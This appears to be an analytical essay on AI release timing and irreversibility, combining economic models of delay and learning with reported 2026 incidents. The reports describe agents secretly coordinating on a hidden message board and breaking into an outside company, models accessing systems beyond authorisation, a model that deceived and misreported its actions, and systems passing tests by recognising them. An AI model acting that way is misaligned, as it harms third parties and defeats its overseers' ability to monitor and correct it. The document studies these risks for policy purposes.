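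In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. The harm came before any release. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been working together for months beforehand, using a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks to improve its security and monitoring. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. So it could stop and restart its own work with a delay of a few weeks, but it could not undo the break-in.

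Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. An experimental OpenAI model also gained access to an Australian health database.

How quickly a developer can stop a system affects how much harm remains afterward. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That delay probably mattered little if the agent only consulted a chatbot, but an agent attacking other people's computers could do a great deal of damage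 in the same time.

Developers can make these early steps more reversible. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it had paused internal activities with its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later described encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring everything the model does, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Encryption matters because a developer can delete its own copies of the weights but not stolen ones, so a theft would make training the model as irreversible as publishing it.

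Internal use can also have lasting effects even when nothing visibly goes wrong. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, and switching off a model does not remove its contributions to its successor. If those contributions contained an unnoticed flaw, the developer would have to find it or start again.

### Deciding not to release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them.

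This is close to what the company in the running example does when it waits, learns that its system is unsafe and shelves it. OpenAI moved on easily from the decision. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). The release doesn't prove that OpenAI had solved the problems it found in GPT-6.1.

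A developer that shelves a release still has a trained model that behaves badly, and has to decide whether to use it internally, keep it for study or delete it. After the Hugging Face breach, it would be a mistake to treat a shelved model as harmless.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

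Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company "must abruptly disable" the models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

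A developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost at once, and a government can make it do so. The developer can also bring the model back, so acting on a false alarm need not be a permanent mistake. Anthropic believes the alarm over Fable 5 was largely false. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

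The suspension was lifted, but it had cut off every customer for 19 days, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. Anthropic says the filter it added blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Users kept whatever they obtained in the first three days. If Fable 5 had given someone the means to carry out a serious attack, suspending it would have stopped further requests but not that attack. However, Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported method gave users nothing they could not have got from other models.

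Governments are also seeking more power to force withdrawals. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In August, the European Union gained powers to inspect models before they are released there and to restrict their sale. These measures can make it more likely that a hosted model can still be withdrawn. They can't affect copies outside a company's control, and the EU can only restrict access to its own market.

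### Coming to depend on a model

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its public release. Few customers can have reorganised their work around it by then, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The case therefore shows that withdrawing a model early can cause fairly little disruption, but it is weak evidence about how disruptive withdrawal would be after several years of use.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule operations. In the first month, staff could return to the old system in an afternoon. After five years, the old system may no longer exist, and the people who knew how to run it may have left. The developer could switch off the model as easily as before, but doing so would now harm patients. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer and the government would have to weigh that danger against the harm of withdrawing it.

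Unlike the other steps, dependence on AI can develop without anyone deciding on it. Each hospital or ministry sensibly adopts a helpful tool, and together those choices make the tool very hard to withdraw. No single organisation can reverse this, and each has little reason to consider how its own adoption makes withdrawal harder for the others. Organisations can limit their dependence by keeping alternatives running and staff trained to use them, though that costs money every year.

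Suspending a model that cyber defenders use could itself cause irreversible harm if attackers have similar tools. Cyber defence may be the first area where this matters. The US government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations on 26 June, before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic has since argued that defenders need certainty about their access to powerful models.

### Publishing weights and methods

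In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its planned open-weight model for further safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

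This is Arrow and Fisher's argument in practice. Altman also said that OpenAI was not sure how long the tests would take, which makes it hard to weigh the delay against its benefits.

Publishing a model's weights and publishing its methods are separate decisions. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company confirmed the general design and left out a crucial part of how it works. Companies such as Meta and Mistral had also published weights while withholding proprietary details.

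Publishing a model's weights and publishing a training method are both permanent. Anyone with a suitable computer can run published weights, so a mistaken release could do harm within days. Using a published method to build a powerful model takes far more money and computing, so the harm is likely to come more slowly, and governments may have more chances to respond. But a method can go on improving new models long after a particular set of weights is obsolete, and a developer that later finds a danger in the method can only warn people about it.

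### Losing control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer stop it or correct what it does. This loss can be temporary. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company's approval, but OpenAI was still able to pause its training afterwards. Control would be much harder to regain if a system ran on computers nobody could identify, or if it could prevent the people responsible from shutting it down.

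Governments might still have options, such as disconnecting large parts of the world's computing, but that would be extremely expensive and might not work. In the least reversible cases, nobody could respond to any later discovery about the system, however important.

No developer plans to lose control of an AI system, so nobody gets to wait for more information and then decide whether to lose it. The decision has to come earlier, when a company chooses whether to train a system or how to use it. A company can normally delete what a training run produces, but the run may have some chance of leading to an outcome that nobody can reverse, so it is uncertain whether the training is reversible.

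### When nobody knows whether a step is reversible

Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, examined how much to invest in a policy that may turn out to be irreversible. If policymakers might be unable to scale it down later, they should invest less at first than if they knew they could. If they might be unable to scale it up, they should invest more. If they might be unable to change it in either direction, the best initial investment could be higher or lower.

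For example, a company unsure whether it could later restrict access to a model should start with fewer users. A government that doubts it could quickly expand its team of AI experts in an emergency should start with a larger team.

Mäler reached a similar result for developing land. When people don't know whether development can be reversed, the best amount to develop is between what would be best if they knew it was reversible and what would be best if they knew it was irreversible. That amount falls as the chance of irreversibility rises. In the running example, the company can only release the system or wait, so the chance of irreversibility changes its decision only if it is large enough.

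Let r be the chance that the company can't withdraw its system after releasing it. Suppose that using the system would reveal whether it is safe, just as waiting would. If it proves unsafe, the company withdraws it at no cost and in time to prevent the damage, unless withdrawal is impossible. Releasing now is then worth

B + pG − r(1 − p)H = 10 + 80 − 40r = 90 − 40r

If r is 1, releasing now is worth the original 50. If r is 0, releasing now is worth 90, because the company earns the immediate benefit and can still avoid the harm. Waiting is still worth 80, so it is better only when r is greater than 0.25.

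In general, waiting is better when r is greater than B divided by (1 − p)H, so a larger possible harm justifies waiting at a smaller r. If H were 2,000 instead of 200, waiting would be better whenever r was above 2.5 per cent, so a company that was 97 per cent confident it could switch off its system could still have good reason to wait.

The calculation assumes that the company withdraws an unsafe system before it does any damage. If the system does 30 of its 200 damage before withdrawal, waiting is better when r is above about 12 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. If it does more than 50 before withdrawal, waiting is better even if the company is certain that it can withdraw the system. For an AI system that acts quickly, the damage done before withdrawal may matter more than whether an off switch exists.

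The Hugging Face breach, however, shows that waiting can also do harm. Harm from tests the company would run anyway doesn't affect the comparison. But if the extra tests during the delay had an expected harm of 5, waiting would be worth 75 and would be justified only if r were above 37.5 per cent.

Being able to withdraw a system is useful only if the company finds out that it should. If nobody learned anything after the release, the company would leave the system in use, and releasing it would be worth 50 whatever r was. The economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms from AI are hard to assess without real use. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work from Economic Policy, notes that people can act on what they learn from use only if they can "un-deploy" the system or fix it later.

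Viscusi also found that the best achievable result is convex in the chance of irreversibility. In the running example, it falls from 90 to 80 as r rises from 0 to 0.25, then stays at 80 because the company waits. Because of this convexity, it helps to find out early whether a withdrawal would work.

Suppose the chance r that the company could not withdraw the system after release is 0.25, so that releasing now and waiting are both worth 80. If a rehearsal showed beforehand whether withdrawal was possible, the company would release the system in the 75 per cent of cases where it was, for 90, and wait in the others, for 80. The average is 87.5, so the rehearsal is worth up to 7.5 to the company. Fable 5's suspension was an unplanned rehearsal of this kind, although a system that resisted being switched off would be a harder test.

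### Whether every action is irreversible

Some people object that every action is irreversible in some respect. A developer can't get back the electricity it used in training, and nobody can get back a year spent waiting. They add that, because large changes tend to be the hardest to reverse, the argument would favor delaying large changes in general, including the industrial revolution.

A step in AI development is irreversible, in the sense that matters here, if it leaves people less able to respond to what they learn later. Judging a step therefore means asking what people might find out, what they would then want to do, and whether the step would stop them. The electricity used in training cannot be recovered, but it is only a cost, which the developer should count before starting. Publishing a model's weights may prevent the developer from withdrawing the model after discovering a serious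 danger.

In the running example, this loss is r(1 − p)H, which is the chance that the system is both unsafe and impossible to withdraw, multiplied by the harm. Even a completely permanent step can have zero loss if nothing the company could discover would make it want to withdraw the system.

Although the industrial revolution was large and hard to reverse, delaying it would have had quasi-option value only if people could have used the time to learn something that changed how they industrialised. That is doubtful, since people learned most of what they know about its effects by living with them. Anyone arguing for a delay in AI has to show that people could learn something useful by waiting this time, and the size of the change is not enough to show that.

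The objection is right that waiting has irreversible effects too, as it does in climate policy. Someone who dies of a disease that an earlier release would have cured can't benefit from a later one. Weighing the options that a step closes against those that delaying it closes is fairly easy for published weights, since everyone agrees that nobody can recall them. It is much harder for training, because people who agree on every fact in the table could still disagree about whether the chance of losing control is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

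## Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

In the running example, the company always learns the truth by waiting. Every result in favour of delay has rested on some version of that assumption. If a company can find out whether a system is safe only by deploying it, the company learns nothing by waiting, and the prospect of learning becomes a reason to deploy.

### Information that only development yields

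Freeman (1984) raised this problem for land in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*. The article contains his mistaken definition of quasi-option value, but it also describes a planner who can find out what the land is worth only by developing some of it. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently that year. Fisher and Hanemann called this *dependent learning*, in contrast to the independent learning that Arrow and Fisher had assumed. With dependent learning, a planner who leaves all the land alone learns nothing, and both 1984 papers concluded that the planner should develop at least a small part of it now.

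Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, reveals everything. Suppose the company could learn whether its system is safe by releasing it to 1 per cent of users, but could never withdraw it from them. It would earn 0.1 at once, expect 0.4 of harm among those users, and expect a later gain of 80 from releasing to everyone else if the system proved safe. The trial is worth 79.7, almost as much as the 80 from waiting when waiting reveals the truth, and far more than the 50 from releasing to everyone now. So dependent learning need not change the decision much, because the company still withholds its system from 99 per cent of users until it knows more.

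Fisher and Hanemann accepted Freeman's logic but thought it applied mainly to uncertainty about what a project will earn, as in their oil well example, and seldom to uncertainty about what it will destroy. They argued that when development is the only source of information, the right policy depends on how much development the planner needs in order to learn. If developing the first hectare reveals nearly everything, the planner doesn't need to develop more for the sake of information.

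AI doesn't fit neatly into either of their categories. The main uncertainty is about harm, as with the valley, but the harm would come from the system itself, so researchers can't study the harm without the system.

### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and the more powerful it has become by then, the more damage it does in every sector using it. A sector using it when the disaster strikes may be unable to switch back.

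In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner does not know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that one will ever come. Their illustration starts with a 20 per cent probability of disaster. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, to allow for lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The planner's estimate therefore falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

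The planner is risk neutral and should let a sector adopt when

gain from using the technology this year

is greater than

chance that the disaster strikes this year × chance that the sector can't switch back × lasting loss if it can't.

This repeats the running example's comparison between B and r(1 − p)H every year. The sectors that would suffer least adopt first, and adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

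In the second result, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption. A technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly, and when its distant benefits are enormous, a short delay takes away only a small part of them. This holds only when the damage is larger than what the technology produces; if the damage is smaller, faster improvement favors faster adoption.

In this illustration the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and for that reason alone little is lost by waiting. The model's treatment of learning is a more serious problem. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a year without a disaster is equally strong evidence of safety whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this as a simplification, and add that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. On their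 figures, however, the slower-improving technology has no users for about the first 18 years, and the planner still counts those years as evidence that it is safe. If those years taught the planner nothing, the same rule would delay adoption in the first sector until about year 37. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and leave experiments of that kind to future work.

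### Learning that comes with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people learn by doing. He calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it can take place away from the market.

A regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage h (written d in Gans). The chance that AI is harmful is μ, and the regulator gives the second period a weight δ between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator discovers this after the first period equals the share of the economy that adopted it, so the regulator learns nothing without some adoption.

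Suppose first that the regulator can reverse adoption. Adopting fully now is worth

b − μh + δ(1 − μ)b

because the regulator accepts the damage for one period and continues only if AI proves safe. This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (h + δb)

Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm, μ, is below b/h. If b is 10, h is 30 and δ is 0.8, a regulator who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI when the chance of harm is below 33 per cent, and one who will learn from use should adopt it below 47 per cent. The January 2024 draft has h − δb in the denominator of the second limit, which would raise it to 82 per cent. That is too high, because at a 60 per cent chance of harm adoption is worth 10 − 18 + 3.2, or −4.8.

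If adoption is permanent, starting with a share x is worth

(x + δ)(b − μh) + δμ(h − b) × x(1 − x)

when the regulator goes on to full adoption unless it discovers harm. The first part is the value of adopting x now and everything later without learning anything. The second part is what learning saves. The regulator discovers the harm with a chance of x and can then protect the 1 − x of the economy that hasn't yet adopted. Starting very small makes a discovery unlikely, while starting very large leaves little to protect, so x(1 − x) is largest at one half. The best share is

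x = 1/2 + (b − μh) / (2μδ(h − b))

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. If even the best share has a negative value, the regulator should not adopt AI at all. The draft misprints this formula too. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, its version gives a first-period share of 90 per cent, when the regulator should choose 60. Its upper limit for partial adoption is also too high. In this example it is 42 per cent, but partial adoption stops being worthwhile at about 37.

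The table shows the best first-period share for the same b, h and δ. In the "research" column, separate research reveals the harm half the time, whether or not anyone adopts.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody learns anything | Research, adoption permanent | Use, adoption reversible | Use, adoption permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
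| 30 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 | 100 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 35 per cent | 0 | 0 | 100 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 45 per cent | 0 | 0 | 100 per cent | 0 |
| 60 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When adoption is permanent, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more careful, wherever the information comes from. This regulator, who puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent, would adopt fully if there were no prospect of learning. A pessimistic regulator, who puts it at 35 per cent, would refuse without that prospect, and adopts only if the information comes from using the technology. Gans (2025), in the version published in *Economic Policy*, reached the same general conclusion that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse it.

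The conclusion is much weaker for very large harms. In the reversible case, a regulator should accept a chance of harm of up to b/h without learning. The prospect of learning raises that limit, but always to less than 2b/h. If the damage could be a thousand times the benefit, the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to a little under 0.2 per cent. It would rise further if the second period represented a much longer future, but the regulator might still learn about a catastrophe only when it happens.

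### How much a delay has to reveal

Both kinds of learning fit into the running example. Let w be the chance that a delay reveals the danger if the system is unsafe. If the company waits and finds nothing wrong, it releases the system, so waiting is worth

pG − (1 − w)(1 − p)H = 80 − 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w

Releasing now is worth 50, so waiting is better only if w is greater than 0.25. The delay must catch more than a quarter of the systems that would turn out to be dangerous, but it doesn't have to catch them all.

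The company needs better research if its tests also raise false alarms. Suppose one safe system in ten fails the tests and the company shelves every system that fails. Waiting is then worth 32 + 40w, and w has to be above 0.45 for waiting to be worthwhile. This time the size of the later gain does matter, because the company loses that gain when it shelves a safe system.

Use can reveal the danger too. Let d be the chance that it comes to light after release, and r, as before, the chance that the company can't withdraw the system. If a withdrawal would come in time to prevent the harm, releasing now is worth 50 + 40d(1 − r), and waiting is better only when

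w > 0.25 + d(1 − r)

With d at 0.5 and r at 0.2, for example, w would have to be above 0.65. If the company publishes the weights, r is 1 and w only has to be above 0.25, no matter how much the company would learn from use, because it can't act on what it learns.

Researchers can usually go on studying a system after its release, so d is often at least as large as w. In that case, waiting can be worthwhile only if w multiplied by r is greater than 0.25. The delay must be informative, and there must also be a good chance that the company would learn the same thing after release but be unable to act on it. The calculation is too favorable to early release, however, because users often discover a danger by being harmed by it.

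A company that can't withdraw its system can still release it to some users first. If the chance of discovering the danger is equal to the share x who have the system, and the delay reveals nothing by itself, the release is worth

40 + 10x + 40x(1 − x)

The best share is 62.5 per cent, which makes the release worth 55.6, compared with 50 for releasing to everyone and 40 for waiting and learning nothing.

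The first release, to more than half of all users, is too large to be much of a trial because information arrives only in proportion to use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use a more flexible relationship between use and learning. In their model of beta testing, a developer gives an algorithm to a limited group of users before deciding on a full release, and the chance of learning rises quickly with the first testers and more slowly after that. They assume that the developer can withdraw the algorithm, but the shape of the relationship matters just as much when withdrawal is impossible. The table shows this for the running example, with a permanent release and no other source of information.

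| Chance that use reveals the danger | Best share of users now | Chance of discovery at that share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain once 1 per cent of users have the system | 1 per cent | 100 per cent | 79.7 |
| Square root of the share | 44 per cent | 67 per cent | 59.3 |
| Equal to the share | 62.5 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 55.6 |
| Square of the share | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 53.2 |
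| None | 100 per cent | 0 | 50 |

The fourth row describes dangers that appear mainly at scale, such as a model's effect on elections or the job market. A small trial would reveal very little about them. Releasing widely is then the best of some poor choices, and the company gains only 3.2 from being able to learn.

Attanasi and Montesano allow both kinds of learning at once, and call the extra gain from learning by use the "testing value". They found that it often makes partial development the best choice, and can lead a planner to preserve more than it otherwise would. The running example gives similar results if research and use have independent chances of finding the danger, with the chance from use equal to the share of users. As w, the chance that research finds the danger, rises from zero to 0.25, the best early share falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent. At a w of 0.5 it is 25 per cent,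 and once w reaches 0.625 the company should release nothing until the research is done.

### What tests reveal about AI

Whether learning is dependent or independent varies with the step a company is considering. Tests inside a company provide independent learning about whether to release a system, because they don't require a release. But they are dependent learning about whether to train the system, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. Amodei saw this difficulty with a pause in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. A company can also learn from offering a hosted model before it decides whether to publish the weights. The case for waiting to learn is therefore strongest for publishing weights and weakest for training.

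Internal tests sometimes change a decision, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Those tests gave the company information it could act on before any customer had the model.

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of how much a developer can miss. OpenAI overlooked its agents' message board for months, even though the agents were running on the company's own systems, where observation should be easiest. The length of a delay is a poor measure of w, because people learn little by waiting if they aren't looking in the right place.

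The weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards was found within days of its release by skilled researchers looking for such weaknesses, not by ordinary customers. Anthropic could have asked people like them to do the same work before the release, so this is less clearly a case of learning from use than it seems. If Anthropic's account is right, the episode was also largely a false alarm, of the kind that raises the necessary w from 0.25 to 0.45.

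Some developers believe they can't learn enough without releasing their systems. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". They also report that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

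A restricted release reveals most about people who resemble its first users. If a company chooses those users because it trusts them, it may learn how the model fails when honest people use it, but very little about what criminals would do with it.

In Gans's discussion, testing before release works well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works badly when the outcome depends on how people adapt. Gans's example is a chatbot in schools, which may at first make students harder to assess and less motivated, but over several years might give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial would find the early harm and miss the later benefit, so a regulator relying on it could hold back something useful. A new social media algorithm could have the opposite problem, looking harmless in a trial and later changing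 how people behave. In a June commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

By this reasoning, tests should be best at measuring what a system can do. A tester can ask a model to break into a computer on a closed network and see whether it succeeds. Tests should be worst at measuring gradual social effects, such as how far hospitals come to depend on a model. The dangers that worry Amodei most fall somewhere in between, because they concern what a system is inclined to do when it has the chance.

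A test of inclinations is reliable only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose tests would otherwise catch 60 per cent of dangerous systems (w = 0.6), which makes waiting worth 64. If half of the systems that would have been caught recognised the tests and passed, w would fall to 0.3 and waiting would be worth 52, barely more than releasing now. If two-thirds did, w would fall to 0.2, waiting would be worth 48, and the company would appear to do better by releasing at once.

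That last conclusion is misleading, because the company's 80 per cent confidence that its system is safe probably came from the same kind of test. If the tests are easy to see through, the company should be less confident that the system is safe, as well as less hopeful about what a delay will reveal. If its estimate falls to 60 per cent, releasing now is worth 10 + 60 − 80 = −10, and releasing after an uneventful delay with w at 0.2 is worth −4. Both are losses, so the company should hold the system back until it has better tests.

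Developers can't estimate w from the record of failures that tests have caught, because that record omits dangerous systems that passed. They could estimate it by giving testers a system with a deliberately planted fault and counting how often they find it. That estimate would probably be too high, because engineers can only plant faults that somebody has already imagined, and testers are more likely to find those.

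## How much safety a delay can buy

In the running example so far, a delay has only helped the company find out whether its system is safe. People who ask for more time, Amodei among them, usually also hope that researchers will use it to make AI systems less dangerous.

Suppose the company learns nothing by waiting, but its researchers use the time to make improvements that would repair half of all unsafe systems. The chance that the company's system is unsafe then falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Releasing it after the delay is worth 90 − 20 = 70, compared with 50 for releasing it now. Waiting is better, even though quasi-option value is zero.

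Repairing an unsafe system is worth more than detecting it, because a company that only detects one shelves it and avoids the loss of 200, while a company that repairs one also collects the gain of 100. The value of waiting rises by 4 for every 10% of unsafe systems that tests catch and by 6 for every 10% that researchers repair. A delay is therefore worthwhile if researchers would repair more than a sixth of unsafe systems during it, or if tests alone would catch more than a quarter.

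The later gain G affects the choice again, because repairs turn failures into successes. If G were 10,000 instead of 100, the company should wait even if the delay would repair only one unsafe system in 200. Enormous future benefits are then a reason to wait, provided the delay doesn't lose any of them.

Repairs and tests partly substitute for each other. Once researchers have repaired half of the unsafe systems, perfect tests raise the value of waiting from 70 to 90. Quasi-option value is therefore 20 rather than 40, because fewer unsafe systems remain for the tests to find.

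Many models merge the two benefits into a single rate of safety progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with such a model and then separates them. In his second version, nobody knows the true chance that the system will cause a catastrophe. Safety work lowers that chance, and developers run a new test each time it has fallen by another 20 per cent. A system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe fails one test in five, and a system with a 10 per cent chance fails one in ten, so the tests identify very dangerous systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. Bostrom finds that the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and carry on working if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. He adds that tests are worth much less if the people in charge won't let the results change their decision.

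### State risk and step risk

A delay can also add danger. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a given situation. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth is a state risk, since it is greater over a century than over a year. So is the chance that an AI model already in use will act against its developer's intentions, because it has more opportunities the longer it runs. *Step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far people progress, not on how long they take.

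Suppose a company plans to train ten more models. Each new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each month of running its existing models adds a further 0.5 per cent. If the company trains one model a month, the total risk from new models is about 20 per cent and the risk from running existing ones is about 5 per cent. If it trains one every two months, the first risk stays the same but the second doubles to about 10 per cent. The slower schedule is more dangerous unless the company uses the extra time to make the models safer.

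In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use this distinction to question the view that slower technological progress is safer. If the danger depends only on how advanced technology is, and people will pass through the dangerous stage eventually, slower progress keeps them there longer. They conclude that faster progress probably lowers the total risk, or leaves it unchanged, if governments regulate technology optimally. Whether a slowdown makes AI safer therefore depends on whether safety research during that time lowers the risk of later steps by more than the extra months add.

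### Binder's condition

Damon Binder turned this into a rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In his model, launching superintelligence carries a one-time step risk, and until then people face an ongoing state risk from other dangers. A *hazard* is the chance per month or year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

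The rule follows from the chance of surviving both dangers. Let m be the background hazard and P(t) the chance that a launch at time t goes wrong. The chance of surviving until t is e^(−mt), so the chance of surviving until t and then launching successfully is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor and raises the second. It increases the product as long as

−P′(t) / (1 − P(t)) > m

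P′(t), the rate at which the launch risk changes, is negative while safety improves, so the left side is the proportional growth in the chance of a successful launch.

For example, suppose a launch today has a 40 per cent chance of going wrong, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the background hazard is 1 per cent a year, people should wait about 14 years and launch when the risk is about 9 per cent. Research would still make the launch safer after that, but too slowly to offset the background hazard of waiting another year. If the background hazard is 5 per cent a year, they should wait only about two years and launch when the risk is about 32 per cent.

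The condition depends only on the current rate of progress, so it can mislead if that rate is about to change. Safety research may be slow now and speed up once researchers have a stronger system to study. Anyone who launched as soon as the condition failed would then miss the period when waiting was most useful.

### A ceiling and a deadline

AI companies take many steps, not one, and much of the danger while they wait comes from models they are already running. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this case. In his model the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

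[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and the pace is how quickly F is rising. The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the total hazard.

A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and doing safety research. A regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly hazard. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which Gan calls the productivity of the research.

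His numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The hazard is capped at about 0.05 a month, shared between three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, so it needs at least 17.2 months to comply. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months would be too short and no policy could keep both promises.

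Meeting that minimum isn't enough, because the company also has to use some of its computing power to develop the models. Gan's solution is for the company to spend a year only on safety research, then follow its original development path one year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after the delay it can match its original research effort with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as in the scenario. At 69 per cent, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

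The delay leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who was sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes could choose a milder version that reduces the loss to 4.1 per cent, so better evidence about productivity would itself be valuable.

In Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company learns how to protect against the danger, not whether the danger exists. The regulator also commits to a rule before knowing how productive the research is. A real regulator could check after six months whether the research was working and change course if it wasn't. That freedom would have quasi-option value on top of the benefits in Gan's model.

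A company could keep its hazard just below the ceiling for all 30 months and still run a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The learn-first policy does far better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group offered the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

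Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, far below the 75 per cent in his scenario. When he reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, the required productivity didn't change, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

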